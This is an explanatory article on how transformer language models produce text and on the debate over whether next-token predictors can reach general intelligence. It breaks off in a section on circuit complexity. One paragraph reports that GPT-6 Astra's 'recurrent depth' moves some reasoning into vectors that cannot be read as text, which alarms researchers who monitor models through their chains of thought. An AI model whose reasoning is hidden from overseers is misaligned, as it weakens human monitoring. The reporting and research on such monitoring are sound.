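# Large language models and general intelligence: next-token prediction and what is said to be missing

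## How a transformer language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (usually a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all write their answers this way. Nearly all such models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*.

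Researchers disagree about whether a system built like this is, or could become, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. Many hold that it cannot without further parts. Others accept the same description of the mechanism but deny that it supports any conclusion about AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said soon afterwards that future observers may look back at it as the arrival of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. OpenAI's launch materials make no such formal claim. Most arguments on either side depend on some account of how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. That account can be fairly exact because engineers can write down every step of the arithmetic, although it is much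 harder to tell what the numbers inside a trained network represent.

### Tokens, embeddings and positions

A tokenizer, a separate program with a fixed vocabulary, cuts the prompt into pieces called tokens. It would probably cut "The longest river in France is the" into seven tokens, one for each word. It splits rarer words into two or more. Developers often build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. They start from single characters or bytes, merge the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. Vaswani and colleagues used about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. MiniMax-M2, a Chinese model, has a vocabulary of 200,064, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

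The vocabulary determines how much text fits into a given number of tokens. For general Korean text, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 5.40 bytes per token for Solar Open 2's tokenizer and 4.36 for that of Qwen3.5, the best global model in the comparison. The same Korean document therefore takes about a quarter more tokens in Qwen3.5. The network receives only token numbers, not letters, which is one reason language models have made mistakes on questions about spelling.

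The model uses each token's number to look up one row of a large learned table. This row is the token's embedding, a vector of 512 numbers in the base version of the 2017 transformer and 3,072 in MiniMax-M2.

The order of the words still has to get in somehow. Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a second vector, built from sines and cosines of the token's position:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d)), PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

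Here pos is the position, d is the length of the vector, and 2i and 2i+1 number its entries. For any fixed distance k, the vector for position pos + k is a linear function of the vector for position pos, which the designers hoped would make relative distances easy to learn. They also tried position vectors learned in training and found almost no difference. MiniMax-M2 uses rotary embeddings, which rotate vectors inside the attention step by an angle that depends on position. Solar Open 2 has no positional encoding. Such a model still gets some information about order because each position can draw only on the positions before it.

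### Attention, feed-forward layers and the residual stream

The seven vectors pass through a stack of layers, 62 in MiniMax-M2. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The transformer of 2017 had two stacks of six layers, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. MiniMax-M2, like most current language models, has only a decoder.

Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes three new vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with three learned matrices. Stacked up over all positions, these form the matrices Q, K and V, and the operation is

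Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

For a given position, the layer takes the dot product of the query with the key at every available position, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It divides each dot product by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in each key vector. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the value vectors. A high weight on a position means that much of its information flows to the given position.

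Suppose, for example, that the query at the last word of the prompt, "the", has a dot product of 24 with the key at "river", 16 with the key at "France" and 0 with the keys at the other five positions. With dₖ = 64, dividing by 8 gives 3, 2 and five zeros. Softmax then gives a weight of 0.62 to "river", 0.23 to "France" and 0.03 to each of the rest. The output at "the" therefore comes mostly from "river" and partly from "France". Without the division, "river" would take more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such lopsided weights leave almost no gradient for training, so they introduced the scaling.

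A language model also needs a mask to stop each position from drawing on later text. Before the softmax, the layer sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The layer still handles all positions at once, and *Machine Learning* (2025), a textbook-style account, lists this absence of sequential processing among the method's advantages.

A layer runs several of these operations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own matrices. Different heads can pick up different relations between words. The base model of 2017 had eight heads per layer. MiniMax-M2 has 48 query heads, which share eight sets of keys and values to save memory.

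The feed-forward part works on every position separately, with the same weights at each:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

A feed-forward block expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), sets the negative entries to zero, and shrinks the result back to the vector's initial length. These blocks contain most of a typical model's weights.

The layer adds each part's output to that part's input, so the vector at a position is a running sum of the embedding and every output added so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the vector that started as the embedding of "the" must contain all the information the model will use to rank candidates for the next word.

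### From scores to a chosen token

The next token depends on the final vector at the last position only. The model multiplies this vector by one more learned matrix, which yields a score zᵢ for each token i in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting chosen outside the network. Suppose only three candidates have scores high enough to matter: "Loire" with 3.0, "Rhône" with 2.0 and "Seine" with 0.5. At T = 1 the exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1.6, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score before the softmax, which raises the probability of "Loire" to about 0.88 and lowers the other two to 0.12 and 0.01. A temperature of 2 halves every score, which makes the probabilities more even, at about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15.

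Ordinary code then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. At T = 1, one run in four would continue with "Rhône". This is wrong, since the Loire is the longest river in France, but the network computes the same numbers in these runs as in the correct ones. At a temperature close to zero, the draw almost always returns the most probable token. Operators can also exclude unlikely tokens with a setting called top-p, which keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, "Seine" is excluded, and the probabilities become 0.73 for "Loire" and 0.27 for "Rhône".

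Developers using the newest models do not always control this step. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2, a November 2026 model, to leave out the temperature and top-p settings.

### The loop and what it costs

Say the draw returns "Loire". The software appends it to the prompt, and the network computes probabilities for the token after that. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, write the procedure as

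x⁽ᵗ⁾ = (x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, f(x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾))

where x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the text after t steps and f is the predictor together with its rule for choosing. The same f, with the same weights, runs at every step. Generation of this kind is autoregressive: each output becomes part of the next input. The loop stops when the chosen token is a special end marker, or when the text reaches a length limit.

Because of the mask, the keys and values at earlier positions do not change when the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache and computes only the vectors for the newest token. This saves computation but uses a lot of memory. Solar Open 2, for example, has 48 layers and eight key-value heads of dimension 128. Not all of its layers use ordinary attention, but if they did, it would store 2 × 48 × 8 × 128, or about 98,000, numbers for every token in the context. At two bytes per number, a context of a million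 tokens would fill nearly 200 gigabytes.

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token. A forward pass, which is one run through all the layers, takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses. Attention adds computation that grows with the length of the text, because the model compares each new query with every stored key. Apart from that, a token that completes a stock phrase gets the same computation as one that answers a hard sum, which limits what the model can work out in a single pass.

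The model's weights do not change while it generates text. The model can pick up a pattern or fact from the prompt and use it later in the text, which researchers call in-context learning, but the network retains nothing from the prompt once it has left the context window. Critics count this among the main obstacles to learning from experience.

### The training objective

Where do the weights come from? In pretraining, the first and largest phase, developers run the model over a vast body of text and adjust the weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the standard loss for a model q on texts x of length n as

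L(q) = −E[ (1/n) Σᵢ log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

The expectation E is an average over texts from the training distribution. The probability the model assigns to a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a lower loss also means a higher average log-probability for whole texts.

If the text continues with "Loire", the loss at that point is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If it continues with "Seine", the loss is about 2.87. A text with one token of each kind would have an average loss L of 1.62. Perplexity expresses the average loss on another scale, as exp(L) if the logarithm is natural. Here it is about 5, the same as for a model that gives five tokens equal probability at each step.

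Training uses gradient descent, which changes every weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to each token's score is the token's predicted probability, minus one if the token is correct. If the correct next token is "Loire", training pushes its score up in proportion to 0.31 and pushes the scores of "Rhône" and "Seine" down in proportion to 0.25 and 0.06. Training then propagates these gradients back through the layers and uses them to adjust the matrices that produced the scores.

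The mask lets the model make a prediction at every position of a training text in one pass. Each prediction uses the correct earlier tokens as input, even where the model would have predicted different ones. This method is called teacher forcing, and some researchers blame it for failures of planning.

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Learning anything that helps to predict the next token lowers the loss, whether it is grammar, facts about rivers or the steps of a proof.

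### How current models depart from the plain design

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how their leading models work internally. The best evidence comes from developers who release model weights with a technical report, and several of those reports show the same changes.

The most widespread is the mixture of experts, in which a layer has many smaller feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of a single large one. A small router scores each expert based on the current token's vector, runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs. The model can therefore store a great deal while using relatively little computation per forward pass. Trinity-Large-Thinking, a model from the US start-up Arcee AI, uses four of its 256 experts for each token, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. In Arcee's early runs, some experts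 fell out of use entirely and the model stopped improving until the team changed how it balanced the load among experts. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller general-purpose model with 12 billion parameters that needs only as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 2.5 billion.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active | Operations per token, without attention | Source |
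|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% | 98 billion | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | about 400 billion | about 13 billion | 3% | 26 billion | The Decoder |
| MiniMax-M2 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | 4% | 20 billion | *The MiniMax-M2 Series* |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 6% | 30 billion | *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* |
| Mellum 2 | 12 billion | 2.5 billion | 21% | 5 billion | *Mellum2 Technical Report* |

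The operation counts assume two operations per active parameter. Total parameter counts have kept growing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, according to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*.

Contexts of that length are hard to support with plain attention, because the total computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. DeepSeek-V4 merges neighbouring entries of the key-value cache into compressed ones. Some of its layers then read only a selection of the compressed entries, together with a short window of recent, uncompressed ones. At a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10 per cent of the cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. In A.X K2, each query reads only 2,048 positions, however long the text, and *A.X K2 Technical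 Report* (SK Telecom, 2026) reports no loss of quality on long texts. Solar Open 2 replaces some of its attention layers with linear attention, which needs less computation. These efficiency and quality results all come from the models' own developers. The field has not settled on one approach, and MiniMax-M2 uses full attention in every layer even though its developers had used a hybrid scheme in an earlier model.

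Multi-token prediction changes the training objective. MiniMax-M2, DeepSeek-V4 and Mellum 2 all have an extra module that learns to predict tokens further ahead, alongside the usual loss for the next token. Strictly speaking, then, these models are not "trained only to predict the next token", even in pretraining. In use, the module mainly speeds up generation. It drafts one or more tokens, the full model checks them in a single parallel pass, and the software keeps those that pass. This procedure is called speculative decoding. With the standard acceptance rule, it produces text with the same probabilities as ordinary generation, one token at a time.

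### Post-training and chain of thought

A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into a model that answers questions.

The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on different data with the loss described above. The model still learns by imitation, but the examples are now well-made answers, which often include worked reasoning by people or by a stronger model.

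Reinforcement learning is different. The model writes a complete answer from its own probabilities, a grader assigns a reward, and training changes the weights so as to raise the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ], with y drawn from q_θ( · | x)

Here x is the prompt, y the model's own answer, R the reward and θ the weights. DeepSeek uses a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model answers the same question several times, and training compares each answer's reward with the group average. If a right answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and three out of eight answers are right, the average is 0.375. Training then raises the probability of every token in a right answer in proportion to 0.625 and lowers it for every token in a wrong one in proportion to 0.375 (the full method also rescales these numbers). The method does not use a reference text to specify the correct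 token at each position.

After this training the model has the same layers and softmax, and it still emits one token at a time in the same loop. Its probabilities are now closer to a policy, a rule for choosing actions that training has shaped by results, and no longer estimate how an existing text would continue. The term "next-token predictor" still describes the form of the output, but it is a poor description of what the weights were optimised for.

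Training still includes imitation. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. It then distils the specialists into a single model. This final model writes text, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialists, so it learns to imitate models that have already been through reinforcement learning.

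The most important product of post-training is the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as tokens before its answer. Asked for 47 × 36, a model can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410, that 47 × 6 is 282 and that the sum is 1,692. Each partial result enters the context, where later passes can read it through attention instead of recomputing it. Because the model does a fixed amount of computation per token, a longer chain also allows more computation before the answer. At two operations per active parameter per token, a thousand tokens of reasoning give DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 98 trillion more operations.

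Users of early models got such chains by asking for them or by showing examples. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the move beyond such prompting to a mid-2023 research project. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes the project's first results as evidence that OpenAI could train models to reason on a much larger scale, and writes of "unlocking the capability" of a pretrained model to produce such chains by itself. DeepSeek also uses the verb "unlocks" for its own post-training, which it says further enhances the model's capabilities. The word suggests that both developers think much of the ability already comes from pretraining, though neither gives a measure of how much. Written reasoning has since become routine. Users of A.X K2 can switch it on and off, and Claude Fable 5.2 cannot run without it.

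Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra uses a recent change to the architecture called "recurrent depth", which passes the vectors through some of the same layers more than once before producing each token. Part of the reasoning then takes place in vectors that nobody can read as text, and the report alarmed safety researchers who monitor models through the written chain of thought. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of the technique. According to a vendor's guide, *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, Pachocki put the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions whether recurrent depth has much to do with hidden reasoning. Raschka notes that reusing layers adds computation before each token just as ordinary layers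 do, and that a larger model would have the same effect. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because OpenAI has not published the design, but on either account Astra still produces its text token by token.

### The model and the system around it

The description so far covers a network that maps a sequence of tokens to a list of probabilities, and a few lines of code that use those probabilities to choose the next token. The products people use contain much more software around the model, called the harness, which supplies the model's inputs, tools and memory.

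A model's weights cannot contain today's water level in the Loire. When asked for it, the model outputs a short run of tokens that stands for a search request, in an agreed format it learned in training. The harness detects the format, pauses generation, runs the search, adds the result to the context as further tokens and starts the loop again. The network itself never connects to the internet. Running code, editing files and sending messages work the same way. An "agent" is largely this cycle repeated many times, with the harness controlling what stays in the context and when the cycle stops.

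In a common design for handling images, a separate network cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector of the same length as a token embedding. The transformer layers then process these vectors along with those for the words. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts text and images but outputs only text. Image input also allows a model to operate a computer through a harness. The harness sends a screenshot, the model outputs tokens for a click at certain coordinates, and the harness moves the mouse. Raschka had Astra redraw a photograph this way in a browser version of MS Paint, and describes computer use as a capability that the harness enables.

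A harness can greatly affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a test that places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup used by the organisers, ARC Prize, which removes the model's reasoning after each move. It scored 99.9 per cent on a custom-made setup that lets the model keep its reasoning. Business Standard stresses that the model was the same in both runs. The custom setup may have inflated the higher score, or the standard setup may have artificially reduced the lower one, and the scores alone do not show which explanation is right. Raschka adds that developers typically train a model with one main harness in mind, so a shared harness makes comparisons between companies fairer but may also understate what each model can do.

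Improvements to a model and improvements to its harness are easily mixed up in announcements. OpenAI launched Astra together with an update to Codex, its harness for coding and computer use, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the two together finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol setup on a web-browsing benchmark. That figure does not separate the model's share of the speedup from the harness's.

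Claims about what language models lack are ambiguous in the same way. For example, a frozen network whose context window has been cleared cannot remember yesterday's conversation, but the same network may be able to if a harness saves notes to a file and puts them back into the context the next day.

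## What is meant by general intelligence, and what the argument claims

The term "general intelligence" is ambiguous. Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology to mean systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularised the phrase among computer scientists as a name for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) gives this history and compares nine definitions.

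### Five positions and the evidence they call for

In its Charter, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Under this definition, the evidence for AGI would have to come from performance in jobs. Morris and colleagues like that the definition doesn't depend on how a system works, but they point out that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price. They also object to any definition that requires deployment, since the law could bar a system from a job it is able to do. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), repeats the aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity but doesn't define AGI.

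Google DeepMind's proposal, by Morris and colleagues, rates systems on two scales, performance and generality. On the performance scale, an "Emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The comparison includes only people who have the skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. On the generality scale, a system is either narrow or general. A general system must reach its performance level on most non-physical tasks and be able to learn new skills.

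The scheme makes other definitions easier to compare. Morris and colleagues equate Legg's early definition with "Competent AGI" and OpenAI's with "Exceptional AGI", so a system could meet Legg's definition and still fall far short of OpenAI's. They rated the ChatGPT of September 2023 an "Emerging AGI". The scheme lacked a standard set of tasks, and a later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), offers a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities as a basis for one. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject the scheme's split into narrow and general and propose five levels of breadth instead.

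Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and one of Morris's co-authors, now separates "minimal AGI", which can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg would accept a test in which a system first passes all the typical human tasks, and teams with full access to it then search for months without finding a weak point. The search matters because developers can prepare a system for any list of tasks they know in advance.

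François Chollet built his definition of intelligence around that problem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a score on a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it with built-in knowledge or more training data. A program could play any video game well by storing a vast number of situations, each with a good move, and looking up the nearest match, yet have almost no ability to deal with anything new. He gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI opened the system to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

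For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. It also depends on the scope of the tasks and how far they differ from what the system has met before. If two systems have the same built-in knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. The evidence would be fast learning on unfamiliar tasks, with controls for what the system already knew. Chollet designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles and the ancestor of ARC-AGI-3, to test for this. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers the whole intuitive notion.

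Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the concept of general intelligence is confused, because human intelligence is specialised. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) quotes his illustration, which starts from the roughly one million nerve fibres leaving each eye. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible input patterns, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting them into two classes. A brain could learn only a tiny fraction of these. Fast Company (2025) quotes LeCun saying on a podcast that people seem general to themselves because the problems they can grasp are the ones they can think of.

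Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis concedes that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He calls the brain general because its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he says the same of AI foundation models. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, answers that people don't have enough time or memory. Magnus Carlsen is very good at chess for a human but poor compared with an ordinary computer program. The paper would replace AGI with a goal based on how quickly a system adapts and how wide a range of important tasks it can learn, including some that people cannot do.

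Much of this disagreement is about the word "general". Chollet agrees that human intelligence is specialised and compares it to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved to run on the savannah and can also climb Everest, but they could not survive on Venus. He still thinks it is reasonable to aim for the human range of tasks, provided nobody mistakes it for the range of all possible tasks. LeCun's objection therefore does not count against language models in particular, and one can still ask whether they are general in the sense of being as broad as a human being.

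| Position | What would count | Evidence it calls for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Comparison with paid workers across most of the economy | Some abilities have no clear price |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Matching the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, with the ability to learn new ones | Scores on a broad, standard set of tasks | Choosing the tasks |
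| Legg's minimal AGI, in The Decoder | Handling the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | A full pass, then months of failed search for weak points | The result depends on how well the testers search |
| Chollet | Human-like efficiency in acquiring skills over the human range of tasks | Fast learning on new tasks, with prior knowledge and practice controlled | Prior knowledge is hard to measure |
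| LeCun, in Goldfeder and colleagues | Nothing, since humans are not general either | Speed and range of adaptation, in place of an AGI test | No point at which the goal is reached |

### How the definition decides the verdict

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint by Aguilera Briones (2026), examines how much the verdict depends on the definition chosen. It takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judges it under several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was supported only under the definitions based on task performance. It was not supported under the levels scheme, Chollet's approach or a psychometric definition, which compares a system with human ability across cognitive domains. The economic definitions could not be applied without data on the replacement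 of labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the results are more useful for showing that verdicts can differ than for judging any system. They also predate the models of 2026.

Public statements show the same thing more crudely. When Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told an interviewer that AGI already existed, the working definition was an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Huang said 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Huang and Greg Brockman gave no definition, test or threshold when they later made their claims about GPT-6 Astra.

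Each side accuses the other of moving the threshold. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and two colleagues, argues that recent claims replace the original idea of flexible competence in unfamiliar situations with high scores on benchmarks. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, told an interviewer he would probably have called today's models AGI had he seen them seven years ago. People can raise the threshold in good faith. Many researchers in the 1970s thought that chess required planning, learning and general reasoning. Chollet observes that people do need these abilities to play chess, but IBM's Deep Blue won without most of them, and researchers learned that chess had been a poor test.

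The definition of general intelligence also determines what the next-token argument has to prove. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition should concern capabilities, not processes. By that standard, a next-token predictor that did the required tasks would be AGI, however it did them, so the argument has to be that the system will fail at some of the tasks because of how it works. Critics who think intelligence is partly a matter of how a system reaches its answers can object to the mechanism directly, but they need to explain why the mechanism matters if the answers are equally good on new problems.

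### What "it only predicts the next token" can mean

The phrase runs together claims about the objective, the architecture and the data.

The claim about the objective starts from the pretraining loss, which does not refer to truth or goals. If nine texts in ten repeat a popular mistake, the loss is lowest when the model gives the mistake a probability of 90 per cent. The second premise is that a network acquires only what its training rewards. The conclusion is that a language model imitates the products of intelligence without being intelligent. Marcus puts it this way in the R&D World article, where he calls these models "deeply flawed imitators". The second premise is the weak one, because predicting well may require abilities that training does not reward directly. Reinforcement learning weakens the argument further, because it rewards results rather than imitation.

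The architectural claim is that a transformer cannot be generally intelligent by itself, because it has fixed computation per token, frozen weights and a finite context window. According to this argument, general intelligence requires spending more effort on harder problems and keeping what one has learned. The description of the network is largely correct, though chains of thought and stored notes loosen the limits. Whether general intelligence has these requirements depends on the definition. Chollet treats efficient learning as the core of intelligence, and Morris and colleagues require an ability to learn new skills. OpenAI's Charter defines general intelligence only by results, so a frozen system that did most jobs well would qualify.

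The claim about data is that text leaves out much of what people know, because they learn it by seeing, moving and handling things and write little of it down. A model that learns from text would therefore lack knowledge that general intelligence needs. A stronger version holds that the model's words are connected only to other words. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem, and *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists it among 23 constraints that it argues scaling alone cannot remove. That paper is a lawyer's theoretical argument, not an experiment. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* takes the opposite view. A doctor writing up a case only has to record what happened to the patient, but a model that must predict the next line of the notes gains from having a theory of the disease. On this view, a model can gain rich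 knowledge even from incomplete records if it has enough of them and learns to explain them.

These claims can be true or false independently. A transformer that learned only by reinforcement would not be open to the complaint about imitation, but its weights would still be frozen. A network that learned to predict video would still be a predictor, but the complaint about text would not apply. LeCun accepts prediction but objects to what language models predict. He dismisses reaching human-level intelligence by "tokenizing the world", yet in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* he asks for systems that learn models of the world from sensory input, and he describes intelligence as a matter of predicting the consequences of actions.

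### The reply from levels of description

The main reply is that "next-token predictor" describes a training signal and an output format, but leaves open what the network computes in between. Scott Alexander makes this point on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum uses the resulting brain to do arithmetic, without thinking about reproduction. Similarly, training selected a network's weights for predicting tokens, but those weights may also do arithmetic when the network works out a sum.

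Alexander admits that this comparison is slightly off. Evolution corresponds better to the companies that design the models, because both set up a learning process and leave the details to it. Next-token training is closer to predictive coding, the neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. A child learns addition partly because knowing addition helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". If the theory is right, people are predictors in the same sense as language models. The reply does not depend on the theory, however, because the evolutionary comparison is enough to show that one cannot infer a system's inner workings from the criterion that shaped it.

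The essay also gives an example in which researchers at Anthropic studied the mechanism Claude uses to predict where a line of text will break, a literal case of next-token prediction. They found that the model represents its position in the line as a point on a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space and compares positions by rotating such curves, rather than using a table of how often a break follows each word. Training for prediction had produced a way of counting characters and measuring the space left. This is one narrow skill and proves nothing about reasoning in general, but it is a clear case in which the label "next-token predictor" does not describe the mechanism.

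The reply refutes an inference common in public debate, that a model does not reason or understand because it predicts tokens. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an earlier essay by a self-described non-expert, makes a similar objection to calling a model a "stochastic parrot" or a "look-up table". But the reply shows only that prediction can produce thought, not that it has. Selection for reproduction produced human beings, who think, but also bacteria, which do not. An objective also leaves lasting effects on the system it shaped. People still crave sugar because it once helped their ancestors survive, and a model may likewise do better on common phrasings than on rare ones only because of its training.

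The claims about architecture and data still stand almost unchanged, because neither relies on the word "predict". Chollet's look-up comparison also stands, because it is a hypothesis about the computation, not the training signal. In 2019 he described the deep learning models of the day as similar in kind to a table that returns the nearest stored match. Experiments on unfamiliar problems can test this hypothesis, and Chollet allowed that later methods might generalise better. Alexander's essay is compatible with all these claims. He says that some differences between brains and models may be important, and he leaves hallucinations and the gap between tokens and sense-data to a later piece. As a reader points out in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, the essay does not argue that language models are as intelligent as people.

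### Not now, not by scaling, or not at all

People who accept one of the three claims may draw conclusions of very different strength from it. The most modest conclusion is that no current language model is AGI. It covers only existing systems under a stated definition, and tests can support or overturn it, sometimes within months. It gives no reason to think the next model will fall short.

A stronger conclusion is that no language model will become AGI by scaling, that is, through more parameters, data and computation. According to Fortune, Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems are "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and both he and LeCun said that large language models are not a path to it. Present failures cannot establish the stronger conclusion, because scaling has removed earlier ones. Establishing it requires either a proof that some limit holds at every size or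 a trend that levels off below AGI. Marcus relies on trends, and notes in the R&D World piece that scaling laws are empirical regularities that can stop holding. By contrast, the computer scientist Richard Sutton concludes from the history of AI that added computation has been a more reliable source of progress than human design.

"Scaling" also needs a definition. Bakshi says the scaling hypothesis allows for architectural refinements. If these include recurrent depth, reinforcement learning and a memory managed by the harness, the hypothesis covers most of what the leading companies now do. If not, the companies have already stopped relying on scaling alone, and refuting the hypothesis would have little bearing on their current plans.

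The strongest conclusion is that a language model cannot even be a component of AGI. None of the three claims supports this, since a part does not need all the abilities of the whole. Another part of the system can learn even if the language model's weights are frozen, and a model trained only on text can work alongside one trained on video. To defend the conclusion, a critic would have to show that a general system could not use anything a next-token predictor produces, or that the predictor's errors would spoil the work of the other parts.

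## What a transformer can compute in one step and in many

The best candidate for a limit that scaling cannot remove comes from complexity theory, which classifies computational problems by the time, memory or hardware they require. Theorists have proved that a transformer's fixed number of layers limits what it can compute in a single forward pass.

### The circuit class TC⁰

The proof compares a forward pass with a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each take in bits and return one bit. A circuit's size is how many gates it has. Its depth is how many of them a signal passes through on the longest route from input to output. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth measures how many operations must happen one after another.

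TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. Constant depth means the circuit for ten million bits is no deeper than the circuit for ten. Polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n³. A threshold gate counts the ones among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number. For example, a gate that tests for "at most three ones" returns 0 on the input 110011, which has four. Such circuits can add and multiply long numbers, but they can't carry out a sequence of dependent steps that gets longer with the input.

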